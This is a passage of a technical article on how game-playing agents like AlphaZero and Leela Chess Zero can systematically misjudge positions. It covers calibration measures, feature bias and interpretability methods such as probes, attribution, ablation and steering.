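# Systematic miscalibration in the learned value estimates of game-playing agents

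## What a value estimate predicts and how it can be wrong

A program that plays chess or Go has to judge positions as well as find moves. For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the rules for judging positions by hand, giving set values to features such as a knight or a sheltered king. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from game records or from self-play, which means games an agent plays against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, extended the self-play method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network gives a value estimate for any position, which is a prediction of the game's result, expressed as a win probability or as a score from -1 (loss) to 1 (win). The Go program KataGo follows the same design, as does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program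 that volunteers train in much the same way.

These agents are very strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Can a player this strong still misjudge a whole class of positions in the same direction, for instance by overrating every position in which its own king is well defended?

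An agent can play well and still make bad value estimates. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compared an AlphaZero agent's value estimates with the true result in every legal position of tic-tac-toe. The agent played perfectly, yet it predicted a loss in some winning positions and a win in some losing ones, occasionally with great confidence. These errors alone do not show that the estimates lean in one direction. Whether they do depends on what the network learns to predict and on what one takes the right answer to be.

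### How AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position

AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as

(**p**, v) = f(s)

where s is the position. The policy head gives **p**, a probability for each legal move. The value head gives v, the value estimate. Both heads sit on a shared body. In the chess network that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined, the body has 20 layers, takes in the current board and the seven before it, and passes 16,384 numbers from each layer to the next. The heads work only from the last layer, so anything the body fails to carry that far is missing for both of them.

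Neither head picks the move alone. The agent first runs a tree search, an exploration of possible continuations, of the kind known as Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. A simulation starts at the current position, walks down through moves that the search has already explored, adds one new position at the end and evaluates it with the value head. At every step of the walk it takes the move c with the highest score. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the score as

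V(c) + k · P(c) · √(total visits to all the moves) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average of the value estimates in the part of the tree below c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of times the search has visited c, and k is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). The second term favours moves that have a high policy probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits increase, so the search then depends more on the average value estimate.

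The visit counts turn into a probability for each move a:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

with the sum running over all legal moves b. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) states the rule in this form. With τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and as τ falls towards 0 nearly everything goes to the most visited move. During self-play the agent deliberately plays with some randomness. McGrath and colleagues' version drew its first thirty moves (counting both sides) at random in line with the visits, and it mixed noise into the policy head's probabilities so that the games would not all look alike.

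When a game ends, the agent has a list of positions, each with the search probabilities π from that moment, and a single final result z, which is -1, 0 or 1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the final result, the second pulls the policy head towards the search probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games this way.

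The two heads therefore learn from targets of very different quality. The policy head gets a detailed target for each recorded move, while the value head gets, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game" (in chess the result can also be a draw). If a player stands better on move 12 but loses after a blunder on move 60, the position on move 12 still counts as a loss. Such labels are still useful in bulk because the mean minimises expected squared error. With enough games and a flexible enough network, v settles on the average result that followed position s in the agent's own games, blunders and noise included. In 80% of the games that McGrath and colleagues' network learned from, a player resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the value head's own estimates determined some of the labels.

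Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's search limits the effect of individual errors. A conventional chess engine computes a minimax, the best outcome against best replies, which carries the largest errors up to the root of the tree. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its errors "tend to cancel out". This holds for errors that vary randomly between positions. But suppose each estimate in a subtree equals the right value plus noise plus a constant b, because the same king stays well defended throughout. Averaging removes the noise but leaves b unchanged. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor, partly corrected one kind of bias by randomly rotating or mirroring the board before each evaluation, so that errors tied to the board's orientation averaged out. Chess lacks these symmetries, and AlphaZero dropped the step. Mirroring would not remove b anyway, because the king is just as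 well defended in the mirrored position.

### Three standards for a value estimate

An estimate is right or wrong relative to something, and researchers compare value estimates with three different things.

A value estimate can be compared with three quantities. The first is the result under the agent's own play, measured by having the agent play both sides from the position many times and counting how often each side wins. The value head is trained to predict this result. The second is the value after a long search, which is the average the tree search returns after thousands or millions of simulations from the position. The third is the exact value, the result under perfect play by both sides. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that in chess this can only be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Researchers have computed the exact value for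 chess positions with up to seven pieces and stored it in endgame tablebases.

A value estimate for the opening position of chess can be right for the agent's own play and far from the value under perfect play. Since 2019 Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), its strong networks of the time put the chance of a draw from the opening position at about 58%. If about 58 in 100 games between such players do end in a draw, that estimate is right for the agent's own play, but it is still badly off for perfect play. Chess is unsolved, but Silver and colleagues repeat the common belief that best play leads to a draw, in which case the correct probability is 100%. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) lists figures from 43% to 65% for different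 families of its networks, although the position's exact value is the same for all of them.

Positions with the same value estimate can have different chances of a win, draw or loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero and earlier versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win, so their output was an expected score rather than a probability of winning. If v is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, the expected score is (1 + v)/2. A position with 58% draws, 21% wins and 21% losses has v = 0, the same as a certain draw.

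The right answer by the first standard also depends on the players. Leela's 2023 release can adjust its three probabilities to the ratings of the two opponents. This makes sense only for a forecast of a particular game, because an exact value does not depend on who is playing. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes Leela's evaluation as the expected outcome "under optimal play", but nothing in the training loop supplies optimal play. An estimate can approach the exact value only to the extent that the agent's own games approach perfection.

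A long search can provide a reference value for any position, but it relies on the value head being tested. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, checked Leela against tablebases and found an endgame in which one king move only draws while two others win. The network valued the drawing move at 0.91, though its exact value is 0, and the better of the winning moves at 0.85. The search preferred the drawing move until about 12,000 simulations, so using a 1,600-simulation search as the reference would have made the network look accurate. Even much longer searches can fail, as in a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), where Leela had not found a forced checkmate after 60 million nodes and gave its preferred move a 5.9% chance of winning.

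Whether a value estimate shows defensive bias can depend on the standard used to assess it. Suppose a cramped position is lost against perfect play, but the agent holds it in most of its own games. A high value estimate is then accurate as a forecast of the agent's own results but far too high as an estimate of the result under perfect play.

### Calibration and feature bias

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should turn out correct. For a win probability w and a result Y, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, perfect calibration means

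P(Y = 1 | w = q) = q for every q between 0 and 1

No finite set of games contains many positions rated at exactly 0.6137, so in practice one sorts the estimates into M bins and compares, within each bin, the average estimate with the share of games won. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |share won in Bₘ − average estimate in Bₘ|

where |Bₘ| is the number of positions in bin m and n is the number of positions overall. A perfect forecaster scores 0, apart from sampling noise. Choi, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data*, who use the measure for win probabilities in computer games, object that no rule fixes the number of bins and that changing it can reverse the ranking of two models.

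The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and result:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − yᵢ)²

Since v = 2w − 1 and z = 2y − 1, AlphaZero's value loss, (z − v)², equals 4(w − y)², which is four times the Brier score. The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness, which means giving estimates near 0 or 1, and its best attainable value depends on how predictable the games are. Choi and colleagues calculate that a perfect forecaster would still score about 0.166 if true win chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Brier score alone is therefore little evidence of whether the estimates are biased.

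Research outside games has found that calibration varies between networks, so it has to be measured for each one. Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of 2017 were markedly overconfident, while a much smaller network from the 1990s was not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated.

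Calibration is a property of averages. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes calibration's guarantees as merely marginal, because they hold over all the cases that receive a given prediction, and the predictions for subgroups of those cases may be far off in opposite directions. *Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs accurate, calibrated classifiers that still have this defect, which it measures as grouping loss. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every subgroup that a specified class of computations can identify. They were concerned with discrimination between groups of people, but the definition applies equally well to chess positions that share a feature.

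Feature bias is the average error in the value estimate among positions with a given feature. If S is the set of those positions,

feature bias = (1/|S|) Σ (wᵢ − yᵢ), summed over the positions in S

A positive figure means that the network overrates the feature. The standard yᵢ can be the result of a game, the value after a long search or the exact value, provided one says which.

In an invented example, a value head rates 1,000 positions at 0.60, and the agent then wins 600 of them. The agent's king is well defended in 200 of the positions.

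| Positions | Number | Won | Share won | Estimate | Estimate minus share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended king | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| All others | 800 | 510 | 0.64 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Together | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

All the estimates fall into one bin, where the average estimate equals the share won, so the expected calibration error is exactly 0. The network still overrates the 200 positions with the defended king by 0.15, or by 0.30 on the scale from -1 to 1, but it underrates the other 800 slightly, and the errors cancel in the average. The Brier score is barely affected by the problem either. It is 0.240, and would fall only to 0.234 if the network gave each group its true win rate. Someone who watched only the training loss could easily miss a bias that changes the assessment of one position in five.

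The reliability of any figure of this kind depends on how many games the positions came from. If the 200 positions come from 200 separate games, the standard error is about 0.035, and chance would very rarely produce a gap of 0.15. But positions from the same game share a result, so if the 200 came from only 20 games, the standard error would be nearer 0.11 and the gap would be weak evidence of miscalibration. McGrath and colleagues used at most about 30 training positions per game because of this correlation. The table shows that estimates run high where the king is well defended, but not why. Perhaps the network gives the defence itself too much weight, or perhaps well-defended kings tend to go with passive pieces and the network gives passivity too little weight.

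### A biased estimate and a biased choice of move

An agent can have biased value estimates and still choose its moves well, because search compares moves with each other and only the differences between their estimates matter. Suppose the value head overestimates positions with a well-defended king by 0.15. If the king remains well defended after every legal move, all the estimates are too high by the same amount and the order of the moves stays the same. The bias can change the agent's choice when only some moves keep the king well defended. For example, if an attacking move that exposes the king would win 55% of games and a defensive move would win 45%, the value head gives 0.55 and 0.60, and the agent chooses the defensive move.

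The policy head can also prefer the wrong move when the value estimate is sound. In another of Haque and colleagues' endgames, the policy head gave a drawing queen move a slightly higher probability than the winning move (0.107 against 0.097), while the value head rated the position after the winning move much higher (0.35 against 0.01). The search turned to the winning move after a few simulations. An agent that played directly from the policy head would have missed the win, even though it had evaluated both moves correctly. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports a similar case from Leela, in which the value head rated the winning move at 90.3% but the policy head strongly favoured another. *Policy-Value Alignment* reports the opposite case in tic-tac-toe, where the policy head picked the winning move in a position that the value head rated as lost.

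Whether the value head or the policy head matters more for the move depends on whether the agent searches. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) argues that the value head matters more with search, because replacing it with a random function makes play almost random, whereas a policy head that gives every move the same probability weakens play only somewhat. Without search, the policy head alone determines the move, so a bias in the value head cannot affect it.

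Defensive play, such as that of AlphaZero agents at four-in-a-row or Leela's preference for safe moves, is therefore direct evidence only about moves. It is evidence about value estimates only where someone has also measured the value head's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) did this for Leela on chess puzzles whose solution the policy head missed, and found that the two heads agreed. The value head's mean win probability was 21.6% on those puzzles, compared with 63.0% on puzzles that the policy head solved.

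## How researchers find which features a network overweights

Feature bias shows that a network's estimates are too high when, for example, the king is well defended. To attribute the error to king safety itself, a researcher has to show that the network represents king safety, that the value estimate depends on it, and that the dependence is stronger than game results justify. Probes test only whether the network represents king safety. Regression, constructed positions and attribution give some evidence that the estimate depends on it, and interventions inside the network give the best evidence. Showing that the dependence is too strong always requires a comparison with game results, a long search or the exact value.

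### Reading concepts with probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's internal activations. A concept can be any function that turns a position into a number. McGrath and colleagues give the simple example of the bishop pair, a function that returns 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For harder concepts they used Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate functions for material, king safety, mobility, threats and space. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

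They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, computed the concept for each position, and ran the position through AlphaZero's network to get the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that

g(h) = w · h + b

came as close as possible to the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, to keep the probe from learning complicated relationships of its own. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

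r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c is the value of the concept and c̄ its mean, over 30,000 positions that the probe did not see in training. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. McGrath and colleagues repeated this at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

A high score means little without controls, because a probe with thousands of inputs can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board to measure how much the network's own computation added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether a probe could fit arbitrary targets. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used another control in Hex, a board game where two players fill cells until one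 has a chain across the board. They moved every cell to a different place by a fixed rule, which kept the information on the board but removed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then counted only the probe's advantage on real boards over scrambled ones.

AlphaZero's network encodes many human concepts. After 64,000 of its million training steps, linear probes could predict Stockfish 8's total score from the middle layers with r² above 0.75. Probes could also predict whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and they were more accurate at deeper layers. In the trained network, however, probes predicted threats and material differences best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A poor probe score at the last layer is therefore weak evidence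 that a concept has no influence on the value estimate.

Some of the probes' errors came from the definition of the concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's output differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search plays out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it to some extent. Disagreement with Stockfish's king-safety function may likewise reflect a different definition of king safety rather than a mistake by the network.

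A network can also represent a concept without using it, and a probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested how closely probe accuracy reflects a concept's importance. For each of six concepts, they trained a version of the small neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions, after removing every position showing that concept from the training data. Each version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one, and its loss in rating points measured the concept's importance.

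Having the only queen was the most important concept, with a loss of 31.6 points. The loss was 21.7 points for having the only bishop pair and 10.0 for having the only knight pair. For having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which the researchers invented as an irrelevant concept, the loss was 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Linear probe accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69. Probes detected the bishop and knight pairs almost equally well, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much.

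With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the figure is very uncertain. The pairs of bishops and knights are more convincing evidence that probe accuracy can mislead. The drop in accuracy when the network had trained without the concept was a better guide, correlating with importance at 0.83 to 0.92 depending on the type of probe, but measuring it requires retraining the network. The experiment also measured importance by the effect on playing strength, after search has turned evaluations into moves, and a network can lose strength by giving a concept too much weight as well as too little.

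### Comparing the weights in the estimate and in the results

McGrath and colleagues also examined the value estimate directly. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

to the value head's output on 100,000 positions. Here c is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the prediction between -1 and 1. The weights w show how strongly each concept goes with a high estimate, and fitting them at successive points in training shows how they change.

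By 128,000 steps, with differences in piece counts as the only concepts, the weights had settled near the piece values that beginners learn. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the values that DeepMind derived in 2020 from AlphaZero's predictions: 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, dividing each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to count at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at about 32,000 steps, while space came late and received a low weight.

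A concept that matters late in training may have a poor weight for some time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, looked at 100 games between the versions of AlphaZero at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps. In his view, the earlier version tended to underestimate its opponent's attacks and overestimate its own. However, Kramnik was judging play, so it is unclear from his comments whether the fault lay in the value head or the policy head.

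The fitted weights cannot show whether the final network overweights king safety either, because McGrath and colleagues compared the concepts with the value estimate and not with the results of games. A test for overweighting needs both. In an invented example, a researcher takes one position from each of 4,000 of an agent's own games and fits two linear models:

v = a₁ + 0.30 K + 0.50 M

z = a₂ + 0.18 K + 0.50 M

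An increase of one standard deviation in king safety raises the network's value estimate by 0.30 but the average game result by only 0.18. The network appears to overweight king safety by 0.12 per standard deviation, or 0.06 in win probability. It gives material the right weight.

The researcher can get the same figure from a single fit by using ordinary least squares to predict the error, v − z, from the two features. The coefficient of king safety is then exactly 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, and the fit also gives its standard error. If game results typically lie about 0.8 from the fitted values, the standard error with 4,000 games is about 0.8/√4000, or 0.013, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 100 games, the standard error would be 0.08, and the gap would be weak evidence.

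Correlated features can bias the test even with plenty of games. Suppose piece activity, A, also affects the results, but the researcher left it out of the model. Pieces that guard their own king are often less active, so let the correlation between K and A be −0.5. Suppose too that the network weights king safety correctly and ignores activity. The coefficient for king safety in the results then includes part of activity's effect and falls to 0.30 + 0.24 × (−0.5) = 0.18.

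| Fitted model | King safety | Piece activity |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate, activity left out | 0.30 | – |
| Results, activity left out | 0.18 | – |
| Value estimate, activity included | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Results, activity included | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The first two rows suggest that the network overweights king safety, but the last two show that it underweights activity, so a researcher who reduced the weight of king safety would be correcting the wrong feature. Including activity solves the problem here, but no list of features is complete. Adding features that are strongly correlated also makes their coefficients less precise. At a correlation of −0.95 between safety and activity, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, because safety rarely changes without activity changing too.

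Regression can detect a bias that researchers have created on purpose. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to the evaluations of their retrained Stockfish networks. The network that had never seen a position with only one queen valued the queen at about half a pawn less than the normal network did. The one trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, while the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Gaps in the training data can therefore raise or lower the weight of a feature, though the study measured these errors against another network, not against game results.

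A single weight is also an average over different positions. Tang and colleagues define a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish's evaluation, after a search, when the piece is removed. They trained a model to predict these changes. It predicted 453 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) in Black's favour for a black bishop on g7 facing a solid chain of white pawns, and 950 for a bishop on the same square that was helping an attack. The value of king safety could vary in the same way. A network might overweight it in quiet positions and underweight it when both sides attack, with an average gap of zero. A researcher would have to fit the two kinds of position separately to find such a pattern.

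### Testing an agent on constructed positions

Regression is limited to the combinations of features that occur in games, but a researcher can also construct positions in which one concept decides the outcome. In addition to their probes, Lovering and colleagues used such positions in behavioural tests of an AlphaZero agent for 9 × 9 Hex.

One concept Lovering and colleagues tested is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For the test, they placed a bridge on an empty board and joined it to the edges, so that completing it would win. They then gave the opponent a chain that would win if the agent failed to respond, and added a few random pieces to make the position valid. The opponent attacked the bridge, and the agent passed if it found the reply and won.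 They built 100 such boards for each concept. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. The agent with search began passing the tests earlier in training than the policy head alone.

Failure on these tests is good evidence that an agent cannot use a concept, but success can have other explanations. As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, every test of a connecting pattern could be read as a test of interrupting an opponent who is about to win. An agent that blocked whenever the opponent came close to winning might pass many of them without understanding the individual patterns. Testing for excessive blocking would require positions in which an available block loses and an attacking move wins.

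In their Hex tests, Lovering and colleagues examined the network's choice of moves and did not record the value head's output. A test of the value estimate could use pairs of positions whose exact values are equal, with the feature present in only one position of each pair. If the estimate were consistently higher in the positions with the feature, the network would be overrating that feature. Such pairs are hard to make in chess because changing one thing on the board usually changes others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a threatened queen that shields its own king. Moving the queen away removes the threat to it but exposes the king to check.

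### Dividing an estimate among pieces and concepts

Attribution methods divide a single estimate among the things that contributed to it. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied a method based on the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. The contribution of a piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

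where n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, S runs over every set of those pieces that leaves out i, and f is White's win probability with only the given pieces and the kings on the board. In other words, one adds the piece to every possible selection of the others and takes a weighted average of the changes.

Spinnato's first example has two white rooks against a black queen. The engine gave these win probabilities for White:

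| Pieces besides the kings | White's win probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Rook on e4 | 0.983 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.980 |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 0.277 |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 0.283 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| All three | 0.500 |

Adding the queen to the bare kings lowers White's probability by 0.483. The drop is 0.706 or 0.697 with one rook on the board, depending on which rook, and 0.497 with both. The formula weights these four changes at 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the queen's contribution is −0.56. Each rook contributes 0.28, and the three contributions add up to zero, which is why the estimate stays at 0.5. The queen's contribution differs in size from the 0.497 that White would gain if the queen were removed from the actual position, because it also accounts for boards with fewer rooks.

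The method can also show which pieces two engines weight differently. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish's estimate for White was 0.906 and Leela's was 0.671. The method attributed 0.41 to a white rook and −0.30 to the black queen in Stockfish's estimate, compared with 0.35 and −0.35 in Leela's. This comparison does not show which engine weights the pieces correctly.

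King safety is particularly hard to measure by attribution. An engine cannot evaluate a board without a king, so the program never removes either king, and neither receives a contribution of its own. A researcher could add up the contributions of the pieces around the king, but those pieces also serve other purposes. Many of the reduced boards are unlike any that occur in real games. When the engine rejects one as illegal, Spinnato's program tries it with the other side to move, and if that also fails, it assigns a value of 0.5. The engines also searched each altered board for a tenth of a second, so the contributions explain evaluations after search. A study of the value head would have to run the network without search.

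Researchers can attribute an evaluation to concepts as well as pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, an earlier study of Stockfish, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the engine's neural network with its hand-written evaluation. According to Spinnato, they used Shapley values to measure the influence of concepts such as material, passed pawns and king safety. In a later summary, they report that the network emphasises dynamic concepts and evaluates king safety differently from the hand-written function. This finding concerns evaluations, and the study is the closest of these to the question of defensive bias. But it compares two evaluations, and either could be wrong where they differ.

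### Intervening inside the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) applied attribution inside a network and then altered the network to check their findings. Their agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the end. The network produces a value estimate and a policy, as AlphaZero's does, but the agent does not search. The coin is the only reward, so the value output estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes.

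The researchers grouped the activations of one hidden layer into features, several of which corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then used attribution to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. To find errors, they looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted for a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody could have found it by watching the agent play.

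Hilton and colleagues then edited the weights by hand to stop the network from detecting buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. A second edit targeted enemies moving left and raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, though enemies in the game can turn round.

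These edits show that the features affect what the agent does, which probes cannot show. But the edits evidently only partly removed the network's ability to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent did. Similarly, if removing one king-safety feature from a chess network hardly changes its value estimate, the network may still be measuring king safety in another way.

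The approach also depends on finding features that people can interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate seemed to follow a memorised count of the steps left in the level, and the features responded to irrelevant background objects. The ratings were subjective. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features arise from varied training, but they call this explanation "highly unproven". If it is right, the approach could be hard to use on an agent that keeps meeting similar positions in self-play.

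Ablation is a more general form of the same idea. Researchers remove part of a network and measure how the output changes. Transformers are a type of network now common in both chess and language models. In these networks, researchers often ablate attention heads, which pass information between parts of the input (in chess, usually between squares). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the method, argues that the patterns inside a head can suggest hypotheses about what it does, but only an intervention can show whether the output depends on it.

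In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman recorded how each ablation changed the raw score the network gave a particular move, and repeated this at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effect, became deeper. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, it shifted by 0.88 of a layer in the eight-layer network. Blunders showed a smaller shift in the same direction even though they became less likely, so the rising probability of good moves cannot fully explain the shift.

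An ablation result from one condition may therefore not hold under another, even if the network's weights are the same. For example, a head that matters for king safety at one rating might matter much less at a higher one. Maia-3 also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, but Litman's measurements concern only moves.

Ablation needs controls too, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study of Leela, removed one entry in an attention head, the link between the target squares of the first and third moves of a puzzle's solution. It measured the effect on the network's move choice at the second-to-last layer, using 2,068 puzzles where the correct move ranked first at that layer. Cutting the link displaced that move in 29.9% of cases. Cutting all 4,095 other entries in the same head displaced it in only 9.8%, and cutting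 just the strongest of the others did so in 5.8%. Without these comparisons, a reader might attribute the whole 29.9% to the link, even though some moves led so narrowly that a small disturbance could displace them. This experiment, too, measured move choice rather than value estimates.

Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. Researchers run the network on two positions, copy the activations of a chosen part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. The same study used patching to select the puzzles just described. It patched the target square of the third move and kept a puzzle only if this lowered the network's output for the correct move more than 95% of patches at random squares did. The patch met this standard in 85.9% of 5,597 puzzles. Researchers could study the value estimate by patching activations from a position with an exposed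 king into a similar position with a defended king and recording the change in v.

Steering adds a chosen direction d to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

The direction might be the average activation in positions with a well-defended king minus the average in other positions, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers have steered Leela in this way. If the value estimate rises as α increases, the network's output depends on something the direction encodes. The direction may encode passivity as well as safety, so correlated features remain a problem. McGrath and colleagues also warn that altering activations can produce combinations that never occur in practice, and the network's later layers may then produce meaningless results.

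A clean intervention shows only that king safety raises the value estimate, as it should in a good network. To test for overweighting, a researcher could reduce the king-safety direction and measure the errors again on positions that were not used to choose it. If the network overweights king safety, a moderate reduction should bring the estimates closer to the actual results where one king is much safer than the other, without making them worse elsewhere. A reduction that lowered every estimate by the same amount would change the average error but not the relative weight of king safety.

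## The view that the network lacks attacking concepts

A network can appear to overweight defence because it underweights something else. In the simplest case, it never learned a concept that matters in attack. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) propose an explanation of this kind in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero agents at four-in-a-row and found that the agents outplayed people but missed many forced wins, sometimes because they blocked the opponent when they should have attacked. They inferred the defensive play from the agents' moves and the missing concepts from probes of the network, including its value head.

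### AlphaZero at four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger relative of tic-tac-toe to study how people plan. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the lowest free square of a column. The first player to get four in a line in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far more than the usual tasks in psychology.

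Lin and colleagues' agents followed AlphaZero's design. They played 100 games against themselves in each round of training, and a new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than half of the games between them. The eight best agents were rated on average 90 points above the best human player, which on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 63%. Participants in one of van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments gained about as much over five sessions of practice, so the agents' lead was clear but moderate.

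The researchers then gave the agents 92 puzzles, each a position in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. Solving a puzzle takes a series of threats. The player gets three in a line, which forces the opponent to fill the fourth square, and uses the time gained to prepare the next threat. This continues until the opponent faces more threats than one piece can stop.

The agents failed to find the forced win in about 41 of the 92 puzzles (45%). Lin and colleagues illustrate one failure, in which the agent blocked the opponent's pieces when it could have built threats. They describe the play as overly defensive "in some instances" but do not count those instances, so it is unclear whether excessive defence explains most of the failures or only a few. The other failures could include attacks in the wrong place or in the wrong order.

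The researchers trained probes to predict whether a position contained patterns that human players use. The probes detected three-in-a-row in the value head and in the layers that both heads share. According to the paper's text, the probes did not detect two-in-a-row, but the caption of the results figure describes both patterns as learned. A second method split the activations from 14,907 random positions into a small number of recurring components without naming any concepts in advance. Some of these components corresponded to horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, so the network does seem to represent the directions in which a player can win.

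Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned certain patterns through self-play. To test this, they added an evaluation that included those patterns, taken from a model of human players.

### The human model behind the added features

Van Opheusden and colleagues' model starts from an evaluation much like those in early chess programs:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s)

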